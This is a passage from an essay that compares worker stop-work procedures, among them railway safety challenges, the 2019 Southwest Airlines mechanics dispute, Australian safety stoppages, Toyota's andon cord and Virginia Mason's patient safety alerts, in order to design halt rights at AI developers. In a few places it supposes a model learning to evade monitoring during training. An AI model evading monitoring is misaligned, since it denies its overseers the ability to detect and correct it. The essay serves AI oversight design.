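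If they can't agree, another officer who isn't the yardmaster's subordinate must review the order immediately. The agency expected railways to resolve challenges in "a matter of minutes, certainly not an hour or more". It exempted railways with fewer than 400,000 employee work hours a year, equivalent to about 200 full-time workers, because they might not have a second officer available.

The yardmaster can also send the dispute to the second officer if he thinks the conductor is acting in bad faith. He gets a second opinion on the order, as he would if he thought she was honestly mistaken, but his accusation doesn't end her challenge.

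The second officer can tell her to go ahead if he concludes that the order complies with the rules. He must also explain that federal law may protect her from retaliation if she still refuses, provided her refusal is lawful and in good faith. Before her shift ends, she can record a protest in writing or electronically and keep a copy.

If officers overrule a worker's challenge and turn out to be wrong, her protest can still reduce her own legal risk. The agency can fine individual workers only for wilful violations, and under federal law, following a direct order under protest is not a wilful violation.

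She can also ask in writing for a final interpretation of the rule from an officer the railway has designated for this. He must reply in writing within 30 days of the end of the month in which she made the challenge. The railway must keep his decision for at least one calendar year after the year he issued it, so that the agency can see which disputes people failed to settle on the spot.

### How much work stops

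A challenge on the railways does not have to stop the job. In the conductor's case, the yardmaster may order another employee to push the cars during the dispute, as long as he tells that employee about the challenge and what it concerns. The second employee has the same right to object. Canadian employers generally cannot use a replacement until a case reaches the government.

The Federal Railroad Administration first proposed that "no work" be done on a challenged task until the challenge was over. Railways objected, and the agency narrowed the protection to the person making the challenge. It admitted having reservations about letting a railway order one employee to do what another had called unsafe.

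The position is similar for track workers. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, when one member of a crew makes a challenge, the rest may step off the track, but the worker in charge doesn't have to shut down the job. If the challenge proves valid and the worker in charge left people in danger after hearing about it, that worker or the employer may have broken the rules.

City rail systems have a stricter arrangement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good faith safety challenge*, a transit worker can refuse any assignment she believes is unsafe, even if it breaks no rule, and the whole work group must stay clear during the challenge. A mistaken challenge therefore disrupts more work on a subway than on a freight line. But subway workers don't have to choose between a colleague's warning and a supervisor's order. That choice may be hard for a junior worker who knows the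 supervisor has already dismissed the warning.

### The argument about misuse

The Association of American Railroads and the American Public Transportation Association, which represent freight and passenger railways, opposed section 218.97. They told the agency that the procedure would create logistical difficulties and had a high potential for abuse. They also feared that one unresolved challenge could delay trains.

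In reply, the Federal Railroad Administration put most of the responsibility for avoiding delay on the railways, which could give each supervisor a list of officers to call for a quick review. The agency had considered letting workers write down their protests as soon as they received the final order. In one concession to passenger services, it gave them until the end of the shift instead, so that paperwork would not hold up trains.

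The agency replied that it had not heard even anecdotes about misuse of the existing challenges. It had issued the track workers' rule in December 1996, so railways had been dealing with challenges for about a decade by then. This is better evidence than the oil companies' silence about stop-work authority, because the railways were openly fighting the new rule and were willing to talk about abuse. They had good reason to cite any examples they had from track work.

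This is still weak evidence about rail yards. A track worker who makes a challenge is usually worried about being hit by a train, whereas a yard worker's challenge can delay a departure that her supervisor badly wants. The agency was also defending its own rule.

The agency added that it would consider amending or abolishing the challenge if workers regularly abused it. This gives unions a reason to discourage misuse, but abolition would also take the right away from workers who had never abused it.

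The unions were more worried about supervisors. After the agency adopted the rule, the Association of American Railroads asked it to remove the challenge procedure. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 32 transport unions, opposed the request in its *Letter to FRA on Railroad Operating Rules*. Its president, Edward Wytkind, argued that a second opinion would help stop supervisors from pressing workers to sidestep "clear and narrowly-drawn operating rules" for the sake of productivity. The procedure evidently survived, because section 218.97 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) eight years later.

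The railway association had also argued that the Federal Railroad Administration had no power to create the right, because Congress had already passed a law about refusals to work. The agency answered that a challenge protects a worker's refusal only while the review is under way. It dropped its proposed ban on retaliation, but only because Congress had strengthened the law in August 2007. A worker who suffers retaliation can now complain to the Department of Labor and may get back her job and lost pay, along with up to $250,000 in punitive damages. The agency could impose fines of up to $27,000 but could not award her anything.

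There is little evidence about how the procedure works in practice. The track workers' union BMWED says that workers and the person in charge resolve the "vast majority" of challenges promptly and fairly at the job site. The union has no obvious reason to favor the railways, but it gives no figures. The written decisions that railways must keep under section 218.97 wouldn't provide figures either, because they cover only disputes that a worker took to a final interpretation. Metro-North, a New York commuter railway that already had a broader challenge procedure in 2008, used a form to track every challenge. Such records could show how often challenges fail and whether the same few people make them.

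### What a quick second opinion achieves

In the earlier example of the AI training run, a ten-minute stop would cost $25,000 and be worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeded 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. The threshold for the 24-hour halt was 0.36%. A company that can check a claim in ten minutes can therefore tolerate a very large number of honest mistakes.

A quick review also leaves a dishonest worker with less to gain. The team leader who halted her rival's run on a Friday needed the stoppage to last until Monday. If a second manager had examined the gap in the test results within the hour, the other team would probably have met its deadline. She would have gained almost nothing, even if no one had proved that she was lying.

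Coordinated nuisance stops are harder to prevent. Each replacement worker has the same right to challenge an order, so if ten people object to the same one in turn and each review takes six minutes, the job starts an hour late. A railway could shorten the later reviews by relying on the first answer, as Canadian officials can.

The drawback of this fast review is that the reviewer works for the same company. The Federal Railroad Administration created the procedure partly because it believed that some officers tolerated rule-breaking to get work done faster. The second officer may well share that attitude, and he may also have to answer for late trains. The first officer's subordinates, who are the most likely to be afraid of him, cannot do the review, but his friends and his boss can. The designated officer who gives the final interpretation also works for the railway. Outsiders can examine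 the decision only after the cars have moved.

Suppose the second manager at the AI developer wrongly overrules half of all valid halts. In the earlier formula, *f*, the share of the danger that a halt removes, falls to one half, and the threshold for a ten-minute stop only doubles, to 0.005%. Stopping is still easily worthwhile, but half of the real dangers get through. A biased reviewer is therefore a good reason to let the worker take her case to someone else, not to abolish short halts.

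### Questions that a rule can answer

The procedure works best when the dispute is about whether an order complies with a written rule. For example, the 2008 regulations define a track as clear if it has no equipment or conflicting movement on it, road and pedestrian crossings are protected, the switches are set correctly, and there is enough room for the cars. A second officer can check these conditions in minutes, even if he dislikes the worker and wants the train to leave.

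Yard workers don't have to estimate the probability of a collision, because the people who wrote the rules have already judged the risk from past accidents. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, breaches of the operating rules it chose to regulate accounted for about half of the train accidents related to human factors. AI developers have far fewer accidents to learn from.

This method would still work for some disputes at an AI developer. If company policy requires a test for dangerous capabilities before a training run continues, and an engineer says that nobody has run it, a second manager can look for the results. But suppose the model has passed every test, and the engineer fears from its recent behaviour that it will learn to evade monitoring within a month. With ten minutes to decide, the second manager will probably fall back on what he already believed, so she would learn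 very little from his agreement with the original decision.

Under section 218.97 she would have no grounds for a challenge, because nobody had ordered her to break a rule. A company could give her grounds by agreeing in advance on warning signs that require a pause, but it can't list dangers nobody has thought of. The machine operator's right to refuse unsafe equipment is a closer model for those dangers. Even then, the railway official has the advantage of being able to walk over and test the brakes.

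## Safety stops during labour disputes: Southwest Airlines and Australian building sites

In February 2019, mechanics at Southwest Airlines began to report far more defects than usual, and within days the airline was short of aircraft. The mechanics were in their seventh year of negotiations over a new contract. Southwest concluded that they were staging an illegal slowdown and sued their union, the Aircraft Mechanics Fraternal Association (AMFA), which said its members were doing their job. Inspecting the aircraft could not settle the dispute, because a defect could be real and its reporting still be part of a slowdown. Many railway challenges are easier to resolve, because a second officer can check the track.

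### The grounded aircraft

A mechanic who finds a fault records it in a write-up. Serious faults keep an aircraft on the ground until someone repairs them. Small faults, such as a broken armrest, can wait, but enough of them can also take an aircraft out of service. Mechanics therefore have something close to a right to call a halt.

Southwest Airlines (2019) listed the number of aircraft out of service for maintenance each day in the complaint it filed in a Texas federal court on 28 February:

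| Week beginning | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | 30 | 35 | 47 | 46 | 49 | 39 | 36 |
| 18 February | 41 | 62 | 57 | 61 | 53 | 48 | 37 |
| 25 February | 49 | 45 | 51 | | | | |

Southwest usually had about 14 aircraft out of service. It had 752 active aircraft and needed 717 to fly its schedule, so it could spare 35. On 15 of these 17 days, more than 35 were out of service. According to the complaint, the disruption was nearly double that of April 2018, when the airline had to inspect fan blades on hundreds of aircraft.

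The rise began just after a mediation session on 7 and 8 February broke down. Southwest said it had not changed its leadership or policies in the meantime. It also said write-ups of minor cabin faults had risen by almost 400% to 500% after 10 February. One of the reported faults was a missing row number, although Southwest didn't assign seats.

On 15 February Southwest declared an operational emergency at Phoenix, Las Vegas, Houston and Orlando, and later added Dallas and Los Angeles. Mechanics who called in sick now had to produce a doctor's note. By 20 February the airline had cancelled hundreds of flights in five days, according to *Southwest Blames Mechanics’ Union for Grounded Planes and Canceled Flights* (Dobush, 2019).

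The Railway Labor Act, which also governs airlines, forbids strikes and other organised disruption while federal mediation continues. Southwest asked the court for an injunction and damages. It argued that the reported faults did not affect flight safety, but under this law, whether the mechanics had acted together to pressure the company mattered more.

### The union's answer and the regulator's findings

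In a letter of 22 February, AMFA told its members that the law barred them from slowing down work and denied that they were doing so. It also reminded them, in bold type, of their duty to let passengers fly only in airworthy aircraft. The Texas radio station KUT reported the union's explanation that supervisors pressed mechanics to approve aircraft for flight.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, had already investigated complaints about such pressure. Seham, Seham, Meltz & Petersen (2018), a law firm that represented the mechanics, quoted the findings in a letter to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The firm was not neutral, since AMFA's spokesman worked there, but NBC New York reported several of the same findings.

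In Dallas, FAA investigators wrote in 2017 that managers questioned mechanics who found faults outside their assigned task, seemingly to get them to relax their standards. The investigators described "a culture of fear and retribution". When one inspector found substantial damage to part of a rudder, managers asked him how he came to notice it. The damage turned out to be a problem on multiple Boeing 737s. According to Aviation Maintenance Magazine, some staff had started photographing faults to prove what they had seen.

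At Los Angeles, all but two of the mechanics the FAA interviewed felt pressured and under scrutiny. At Las Vegas, a supervisor admitted under oath that he had told a mechanic to write up damage if he was worried about his FAA licence, but if he was worried about his job, "then I don't know".

The FAA still declined to find that this pressure broke its rules. At Las Vegas it found no evidence that pressure had stopped anyone from reporting damage. This is only weak evidence against under-reporting, because a mechanic who had ignored damage would have had to incriminate himself to say so. One mechanic privately told the law firm that he had a baby at home and would ignore gouges beyond the permitted limits if Southwest wanted him to. Much later, the FAA could not establish that mechanics had signed off unfinished work under pressure, because the allegations were too general to check.

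The complaints about pressure also came during the contract dispute. The FAA noted this in its Los Angeles investigation, according to the Dallas television station NBC 5. A mechanic with a grudge could exaggerate either a fault or the pressure on him.

The FAA wrote two more letters during the dispute. In the first, dated 26 February 2019, it said that an investigation of a safety complaint had substantiated a violation, according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine. In the second, sent to both the airline and the union on 8 March, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, warned that the breakdown in their relationship raised concern about Southwest's system for managing safety. *FAA warns Southwest, union prolonged dispute could pose safety concerns* (Shepardson and Rucinski, Reuters, 2019) reported that the FAA was neutral on the labour dispute and that Southwest called the letter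 "normal protocol". That description was probably fair, because the FAA sent American Airlines and its unions a letter with almost the same wording, which union leaders Garcia and Pantoja (2019) published that July.

On the day of the second letter, the Associated Press (2019) reported that AMFA had sued Southwest for defamation. The two sides then settled their main dispute by agreeing on a contract. In May, 95% of the mechanics who voted approved it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southwest Airlines mechanics ratify labor deal after six years of talks* (2019). Southwest's lawsuit seems to have ended without a ruling on whether there had been a slowdown.

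### Why the jump fits both explanations

It is hard to tell from a jump in reports whether staff have begun to misuse their power or have stopped holding back (the attribution problem). Suppose a group of aircraft has 100 minor cabin faults and mechanics normally write up 20 of them. If they start writing up every fault, reports rise by 400%, about what Southwest alleged, and every report is true. Reports would rise by the same amount if the mechanics kept writing up 20 faults and invented another 80.

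Mechanics could also have been doing something in between. A mechanic might have overlooked harmless faults for years as a favour to the company, then started reporting them when the talks failed. His reports would all be accurate, but he would be halting in bad faith if he wrote up a fault he knew was harmless in order to keep the aircraft on the ground.

The timing makes it very likely that the dispute changed how mechanics behaved. The FAA's findings in Dallas were more than a year old by then, and they don't explain why mechanics in several cities started reporting more in the same week. But the timing doesn't show whether the mechanics had reported too little in January or too much in February. A run of halts during a factional dispute at an AI company would be just as ambiguous.

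### Evidence that could separate them

An independent inspector could check what share of the reported faults existed. A low share would suggest that faults were invented, but a high share wouldn't rule out a slowdown, which can rely entirely on real but trivial faults. A more useful figure would be how many of the grounded aircraft had at least one fault that needed repair before the next flight, but Southwest's complaint doesn't give it.

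The kinds of faults reported also help show whether mechanics were staging a slowdown. In CBS News' *Airline mechanics feel pressured to overlook potential safety problems*, a mechanic said the pressure concerned worn tyres, worn brakes and damage to the fuselage. If mechanics had stopped giving in to that kind of pressure, reports of serious faults should have risen along with reports of missing row numbers. A rise in only the trivial reports would make a slowdown more likely.

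Inspectors could also look for under-reporting directly, by examining recently cleared aircraft and counting the faults the mechanics had missed or ignored. Southwest was sending some aircraft to outside contractors in February. The contractors had no stake in the negotiations, so their lists of faults would have made a useful comparison.

Comparisons with other airlines mainly rule out weather and other shared causes. Travel Weekly's *Dissension flares into lawsuit filed against Southwest mechanics' union* compared Southwest's cancellations with 34 at American, 20 at United and seven at Delta. Comparing Southwest's own bases could reveal more. If reports rose because mechanics had stopped giving in to pressure, the rise should have been largest where the pressure had been worst. The evidence is mixed. Mechanics at Las Vegas and Phoenix, two of the first four bases affected, had complained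 to the government about pressure, but so had mechanics in Dallas and Los Angeles, where Southwest declared an emergency later.

The figures for individual bases were also erratic. Unscheduled downtime in Houston reached 149 on 20 February, against an average of 19, while Chicago Midway's fell to 7 on 24 February, about a quarter of normal. If mechanics had permanently adopted a stricter standard, the rise would probably have been steadier, although daily figures for a single base always vary.

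Messages can be the best evidence of coordination, and Southwest quoted many. One mechanic wrote that going from 20 grounded aircraft a day to 60 after negotiations went badly "is a job action". Another wrote that pressure sometimes had to be applied to the business. These remarks are damaging, but they came from a handful of people in a workforce of about 2,400. In the messages Southwest quoted, no union officer told mechanics to report trivial or invented faults. Southwest argued that the officers used "safety" and "compliance" as code for "slow down".

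Southwest cited a 2001 ruling in which a federal appeals court said that mechanics commonly recognise "work by the book" as a signal for a slowdown. But a Southwest vice-president had told staff that "compliance, compliance, compliance" would be the theme for 2018. If courts treat such words as code for a slowdown whenever a contract is in dispute, a union that sincerely wants its members to be careful cannot tell them so without legal risk.

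Another test is whether fault reports dropped back once the mechanics had their contract. They should have if the mechanics had been using faults as leverage. If the mechanics had instead stopped under-reporting, reports should have stayed high, unless the old pressure returned.

Most of these tests depend on knowing how many problems staff reported before the dispute began. An AI developer could find this out when there is no dispute by having an outsider re-examine a sample of the logs and test results that its engineers had passed as normal. If the outsider usually found that engineers had overlooked many problems, the company would have less reason to suspect a later surge in halts.

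### Stopping work on an Australian building site

When nobody can tell a slowdown from a safety stop, the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof. Canadian employers must prove that a worker wilfully abused the right to refuse unsafe work before they discipline the worker for it. In Australia, workers who stop a job may have to show that they had a good safety reason.

The Commonwealth and every state except Victoria base their safety laws on the model Work Health and Safety Act. Section 84 lets a worker stop if she has a reasonable concern that the work would expose her to a serious risk from "immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". Section 85 lets trained safety representatives, whom the workers elect, direct everyone in their work group to stop on the same grounds. A representative must consult the employer first, unless the risk is so serious and immediate that consulting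 would be unreasonable.

Federal Court judge Rangiah (2023), in *Fair Work Ombudsman v Construction, Forestry, Maritime, Mining and Energy Union*, set out what counts as a reasonable concern. The representative must actually be worried, and a reasonable person in the same position would have to share the worry. The risk does not have to be real. He quoted an earlier ruling that the concern only has to avoid being fanciful, illogical or irrational when judged without hindsight.

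Workers who stop keep their usual pay, but the employer can give them other safe work. According to a guide by Unions Tasmania, a worker who sits in the lunch room instead of doing that work could be taking industrial action, and could lose at least four hours' pay and possibly be fined.

Under section 19 of the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment law, a stoppage is not industrial action if it is based on the employee's reasonable concern about an imminent risk to her own health or safety and she has not unreasonably refused other safe work. The exemption applies even when a tribunal is trying to end a dispute. For example, a Fair Work Commission (2024) order against stoppages and pickets at a rail project exempted safety stops of this kind. *Threat of industrial action over work health and safety risks*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, notes that employers also may not punish someone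 for exercising a workplace right.

### Taking the power away from one person

Under section 65 of the model Act, a court or tribunal can disqualify a safety representative who has used the role's powers for an improper purpose. This is more precise than abolishing the right for everybody, which American regulators threatened to do with railway challenges. The workers can then elect another representative, and each worker can still stop their own work under section 84.

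The ground for removal is the representative's purpose, so a mistaken judgement isn't enough. Section 66 also gives representatives immunity for what they do in the course of their duties. An honest representative who misjudges a risk should therefore have little to fear from section 65. But purpose is hard to prove. To disqualify a representative for calling a stoppage during a pay dispute, a court has to decide why he called it, and his motive will be as ambiguous as motives were at Southwest.

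Disqualification also comes too late to shorten the stoppage that led to it. To do that, employers in Queensland can take a dispute about a representative's direction to an industrial commission, which can arbitrate it.

### The royal commission and the unions' reply

Employers and conservative politicians had long accused Australia's construction unions of citing safety hazards to win disputes about other things. In 2014 and 2015, Dyson Heydon, a former High Court judge, led a public inquiry into union conduct, the Royal Commission into Trade Union Governance and Corruption. Its *Final Report* (2015) set out case studies of "widespread misconduct" in every part of the country except the Northern Territory. The misconduct took many forms, and safety was only one of the subjects on which Heydon proposed reforms. Master Builders Victoria, an employers' group, counted more than 500 witnesses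 and 79 recommendations, most of them directly relevant to construction.

In SBS's *CFMEU slams safety recommendations*, the construction union's Dave Noonan said the safety proposals were "designed to make safety in the construction industry worse". He said that Heydon had never worked on a building site, and that the union could produce photographs and videos of breaches that put workers' lives at risk. Halse (2016), in *Reflections On The TURC From A Union Official*, called the findings "politically laden" and noted that the inquiry was set up by a conservative government that had promised to expose the unions' "dark corners".

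The government's motives don't make the case studies false, and Noonan's photographs would show only that some stops were justified. But the commission could not have shown how often unions misuse safety stops, because corruption investigators look where they expect to find misconduct. Estimating that rate would require a sample of ordinary stops, including the many that no employer complained about.

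### A fire hydrant and a bully

Rangiah's case concerned a school under construction in Brisbane. Early on 21 July 2020, safety representatives found that scaffolding restricted access to the firefighters' water connection. Some also doubted that it had enough water pressure. One representative, Dean Mattas, rang a manager, who said he would come in 30 to 45 minutes. The representatives waited ten minutes and then stopped the whole site, where about 132 people were working. Soon afterwards a plumber found that the connection worked. Work resumed around noon the next day.

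The Fair Work Ombudsman, the agency that brought the case, accepted that the representatives were sincere, but Rangiah found their concern was not reasonable. He reached this view because a fire was very unlikely in the day or so it took to fix the problem, and firefighters could still have reached the water, though more slowly. He also found there had been time to consult.

The second stoppage was harder to judge. The same manager had shouted at representatives and threatened one's job, which Rangiah called "disgraceful and unacceptable". From 27 July to 4 August the representatives told everyone not to work while the manager was on the site, because they considered his bullying a hazard. A union organiser told the builder that the workers would stay out until the manager was gone. The agency again accepted that the representatives believed the danger was real. Rangiah found that the risk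 was largely confined to the representatives, so it did not justify stopping everyone's work. He ruled that Mattas, the organiser and the union had unlawfully coerced the builder.

A building-industry law at the time contained the same exemption for safety stops as the Fair Work Act, and the union's last defence was that the workers' stoppages fell within it. Rangiah replied that those who claimed the exemption had to produce "some evidence" that the workers had a reasonable concern. The union had called several representatives as witnesses but had no evidence about what the other workers feared. He said the natural inference was that those workers had stopped because their representatives told them to.

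Most of those workers had still acted lawfully because Mattas, their elected representative, had directed them to stop. Rangiah held that workers must obey such a direction and are protected even if the representative's concern later proves unreasonable, since they would otherwise have to second-guess him in an emergency. This protection did not cover the employees of seven subcontractors, about 30 people on the first day, because their employers had never agreed to include them in the group that elected Mattas. His directions to them therefore had no legal force. Rangiah accepted that this was unfair to workers who could not have known about the defect, but still found that they had taken unlawful industrial action.

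### Whether the burden deters legitimate stops

In the earlier model, *e* is the chance that a review wrongly goes against an honest person. Moving the burden of proof to the worker raises *e* because doubt now counts against her. If she would lose as much by being wrong as she would gain by being right, increasing *e* from 10% to 50% raises her threshold for halting from about 9% to 33%.

However, the burden Rangiah described was fairly light. A worker can provide "some evidence" of her concern by testifying about what she saw and feared, and a photograph would help. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth has advised employers that even an uncertain risk can justify a refusal to work, and warned them about unions that create uncertainty to justify one.

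Honest workers seem more likely to lose these cases because the risk wasn't imminent or serious enough. In a 2015 case described by the legal news site Mondaq, a court fined 22 building workers $1,000 each for walking off a site over concerns that included low water pressure in the toilets. The court held that the threat was not imminent. In another case, summarised by FairWorkMate, a man named Parker had stopped two groups of workers over poor first aid facilities and lighting. The court accepted that his concerns were genuine, but the stoppage was unlawful because the risk was not imminent. Moving the burden of proof to the employer would probably not have changed the outcome of either case.

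A $1,000 fine should not deter someone who fears for her life. If she would pay $1 million to avoid a fatal accident, stopping is worth a certain $1,000 fine whenever the chance of that accident exceeds 0.1%. Real workers don't calculate like this, as shown by the offshore crews who hesitated despite the danger, and they usually have more to fear than a fine. A fine also deters people more when the danger is mainly to others, as it often would be at an AI developer.

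These cases can't show how many legitimate stops the rules prevent, because workers who are too afraid to stop don't end up in court. Researchers could compare safety stoppages and injuries on building sites before and after February 2023, when Parliament repealed the building law's penalties. For now, the imminence requirement looks like a bigger obstacle than the burden of proof. An engineer who expects a model to learn to evade monitoring within a month would probably not meet that requirement, however good her evidence was.

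## Making mistaken stops cheap: Toyota's assembly lines and a Seattle hospital

When safety representatives stopped the school site in Brisbane over a water connection that turned out to work, the site stayed shut until about noon the next day, a stop large enough to be worth disputing in court. On a Toyota assembly line, a false alarm usually takes only a few seconds of a team leader's time, so managers have little reason to ask whether the worker raised it deliberately.

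### From the cord to the stop

Toyota calls its signalling system andon, after the Japanese word for lantern. A worker who can't get a seatbelt fitting to screw in properly, for example, pulls an overhead cord or presses a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard, and a supervisor hurries to the worker's station to help, according to Toyota's April 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026).

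The line keeps moving until the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, and stops there only if the problem remains. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Liker and Meier, says the team leader has about 5 to 30 seconds before that point. Meanwhile, a yellow light shows that somebody needs help. If the leader and the worker fix the fitting in time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light goes back to green and the line never stops. In an early version, described in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), the yellow light turned red when the team ran out of time.

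Waiting for the fixed position also means that everyone on the line stops between tasks. A worker stopped halfway through tightening a row of bolts might miss one afterwards. Restarting takes time too, because people have to get back into step with each other.

Even a full stop normally halts only one segment of the line. Small buffers of cars between segments, holding no more than about ten minutes of production in total, let the next segment keep working for a while. The popular claim that any Toyota worker can stop the entire factory is therefore wrong.

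Andon is a tiered halt that begins as a brief or partial stop and escalates only if nobody resolves the problem. Toyota's version starts with something milder, a call for help while work continues.

### How many pulls become stops

BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* (2007) reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing* reported 5,000 pulls a day, citing Toyota's virtual tour of its Kentucky plant. That would be 25,000 in a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's number. The two figures may come from different years or count different things, so neither should be used for precise comparisons.

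These figures are also for pulls, not stops. Gemba Academy's writer said he didn't know how often the lines stopped, but his other figures allow a rough check. The plant built 2,000 vehicles a day at 55 seconds each, which takes about 31 hours of running time, shared between lines. If each of the 5,000 daily pulls had stopped a whole line for just 20 seconds, the stops would have added up to 28 hours a day, so most pulls can't have done that. On the BBC's figure, the total would be only 11 hours a week, which might be manageable, so the check depends on which count is right. Liker and Meier's handbook also supports the conclusion that most pulls don't stop the line, since it says that teams clear most problems before the line reaches the fixed position.

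### When the cord goes quiet

The BBC also reported that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cord only twice a week. Toyota surely didn't have a thousand times as many problems as Ford. The BBC blamed Ford's low number on "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers.

Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, later discussed the plant with Liker, and his *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) now includes Liker's account. Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and had created team leaders with no station of their own, so that they were free to respond when a worker pulled the cord. Its finance staff then announced that they would compare Dearborn with a plant that built the same trucks without these leaders, and would abolish the role if it didn't prove its value. Liker thought Ford's old culture had prevailed. He believed the team-leader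 plan would have worked given time, but admitted he couldn't prove it. Workers distrusted managers at the same time as the team leaders' role was under threat, so the 2,000 vs. 2 comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Graban thinks that managers of a plant with two pulls a week should usually conclude that workers have learned to keep quiet. He may be inclined to see silence at work because he has a book coming out about it. But Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, similarly said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

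A fall in pulls is ambiguous, like the jump in fault reports at Southwest. Workers may have fewer problems, or they may have stopped mentioning them. Managers can check by counting the faults that turn up later. Stellantis, which makes Ram trucks, tracks the share of vehicles that need no repair at the end of assembly. If pulls fall and that share rises, the line has probably improved, but if the share doesn't rise, workers are probably letting faults through. An AI developer could compare the number of halts with the number of problems that outside testers find afterwards.

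If workers don't stop the line to fix faults, a much longer stop can follow. In July 2024, Stellantis chief executive Carlos Tavares said that a large enough repair backlog forces a company to "stop the main plant to do the job and clean the mess", according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026).

### Virginia Mason's alerts

In 2002, executives from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle went to Japan to study Toyota. That autumn they introduced Patient Safety Alerts, modelled on what they saw there. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter from an admiring book about the hospital, says that most employees at the time expected to be punished or fired if they reported their own mistakes. Managers worried that mistakes in medicine were so common that "we would never get the line started again", as the head of quality, Cathie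 Furman, put it.

Furman and her colleague Robert Caplan described the procedure in a 2007 paper. According to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009), which summarises it, every employee who sees a danger to a patient must stop any activity that could cause further harm and report it, online or by a 24-hour hotline. One of five patient safety specialists responds, and starts an investigation if the patient's safety is at risk. The hospital grades each alert by colour:

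| Grade | Typical problem | Share of alerts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Has caused or could cause serious harm | About 1% | 24 hours |
| Orange | Less severe, often involving several departments | About 8% | 72 hours |
| Yellow | A slip or a hidden weakness, such as an out-of-date sandwich | The rest | A week |

The times are what the hospital requires, and they don't show how long it actually took to resolve alerts.

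For a red alert, the specialist calls a senior executive, who goes to where the problem arose and decides whether the people involved should stop working, temporarily or permanently. The executives had promised the chief executive, Gary Kaplan, that they would drop whatever they were doing to respond. Employees could reasonably take this as a sign that the hospital wanted alerts.

At first the hospital accepted only "significant" events as alerts. If a doctor and an executive disagreed about whether something qualified, Furman decided, and if she was unsure, she asked Kaplan. This kept any executive from dismissing an alert alone, but Furman said staff spent so much time arguing over the definition that they neglected the problem. In February 2005 the hospital began accepting every concern about a patient's safety or well-being. If an employee overestimates a danger, her alert now gets a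 yellow grade and a slower response, which is much less discouraging than being told she shouldn't have called.

A nurse's dispute with a doctor did a lot to make staff trust the system. She had noticed that a cancer patient was about to start chemotherapy without two required tests. The doctor told her to go ahead, so she rang the chief of cancer services, who agreed with her and told the doctor so. The doctor then rang the nurse and berated her. When she reported this too, the chief raised an alert about the doctor's behaviour, and the hospital took him off work while it investigated. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person. The dispute was easy to settle because it depended on a written rule, as many railway challenges do. Protecting her so decisively would have been harder if she had been wrong about the tests.

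Closing a serious alert is harder than raising one. Furman admitted that the responsible executive sometimes "would just want to get rid of it" before the specialist was satisfied. Since January 2007, executives have had to present every red alert to a committee of the hospital's board, which includes members of the public. The alert stays open until the board accepts that the hospital has fixed the cause, and the board sometimes sends executives back to do more. Care doesn't have to stop the whole time the alert is open, because investigators can make the patient safe long before the board decides whether the repair will last.

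### A warning nobody gave

In November 2004, two years after the alerts began, a technician at Virginia Mason filled a syringe with antiseptic from a bowl, thinking it was the dye for a scan. The antiseptic, the dye and a salt solution were all clear liquids in identical bowls. A radiologist injected the antiseptic into Mary McClinton, a 69-year-old patient. He raised an alert as soon as she woke in severe pain, but she died 19 days later.

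Caplan said afterwards that some people had come into the room before that day, seen the bowls and wondered whether they were safe, but had taken it no further. By early 2004 every employee knew what an alert was, according to the hospital's informal surveys, and about a third had raised one. Even so, nobody raised one about a table that looked ordinary. An alert about the bowls a month earlier would have looked trivial and interrupted very little. The hospital later put the antiseptic on swab sticks so that nobody could draw it into a syringe.

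### What the hospital's figures can show

Staff raised alerts more often over time, and the total had passed 15,000 by about 2010. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that the 50,000th came in September 2014, that the average had reached a record 879 a month by the end of that year, and that the hospital was aiming for 1,000. Staff can see from the target that alerts are welcome, but it could also encourage them to report trivial problems just to meet it.

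The count can't show whether patients became safer, because it could rise if staff made more mistakes or if they were more willing to report them. After McClinton's death, the *Seattle Times* noted that Virginia Mason had reported more harmful events in three years than the city's other major hospitals. A state official explained that Virginia Mason was generally more conscientious about reporting. A hospital could therefore have gotten better press coverage by reporting fewer of its harmful events.

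Claims against the hospital for harm to patients fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. In a 2013 survey, 80% of the staff who answered said that people spoke up freely about dangers to patients, but a fifth still did not say so after eleven years of alerts.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall in claims the alerts caused. The hospital had also tied executives' pay to safety, and had begun to apologise promptly to patients it had harmed and to pay their extra costs. Furman thought patients mostly sued because they wanted an apology and an assurance that the same thing wouldn't happen to anyone else, so claims could have fallen even if injuries hadn't. If claims were unusually high in 2005, soon after a death that had been front-page news, some of the drop would have come anyway.

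A fairer test would compare injuries at Virginia Mason with injuries over the same years at similar hospitals that had no alert system. Such tests are rare. *A critical review of the research literature on Six Sigma* found that most of the studies it covered on Toyota-style methods in American healthcare had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out outside causes. Virginia Mason does provide good evidence that a large organisation can accept hundreds of alerts a month and keep running, which its managers had doubted.

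The hospital didn't need a much larger safety department to answer the alerts either. Before the alerts, it had six claims managers and three nurse reviewers. By 2007 it had three claims managers and five patient safety specialists, one person fewer in all, though this leaves out the time executives spent.

### Why motives matter less

The tiered halt saves money by making most stops short. In the earlier example, an idle hour of an AI training run costs $150,000. Suppose staff call 100 halts, reviewers clear 95 within ten minutes, and the other five last a full day. The short halts cost about $2.4 million and the long ones $18 million. If all 100 had lasted a day, they would have cost $360 million.

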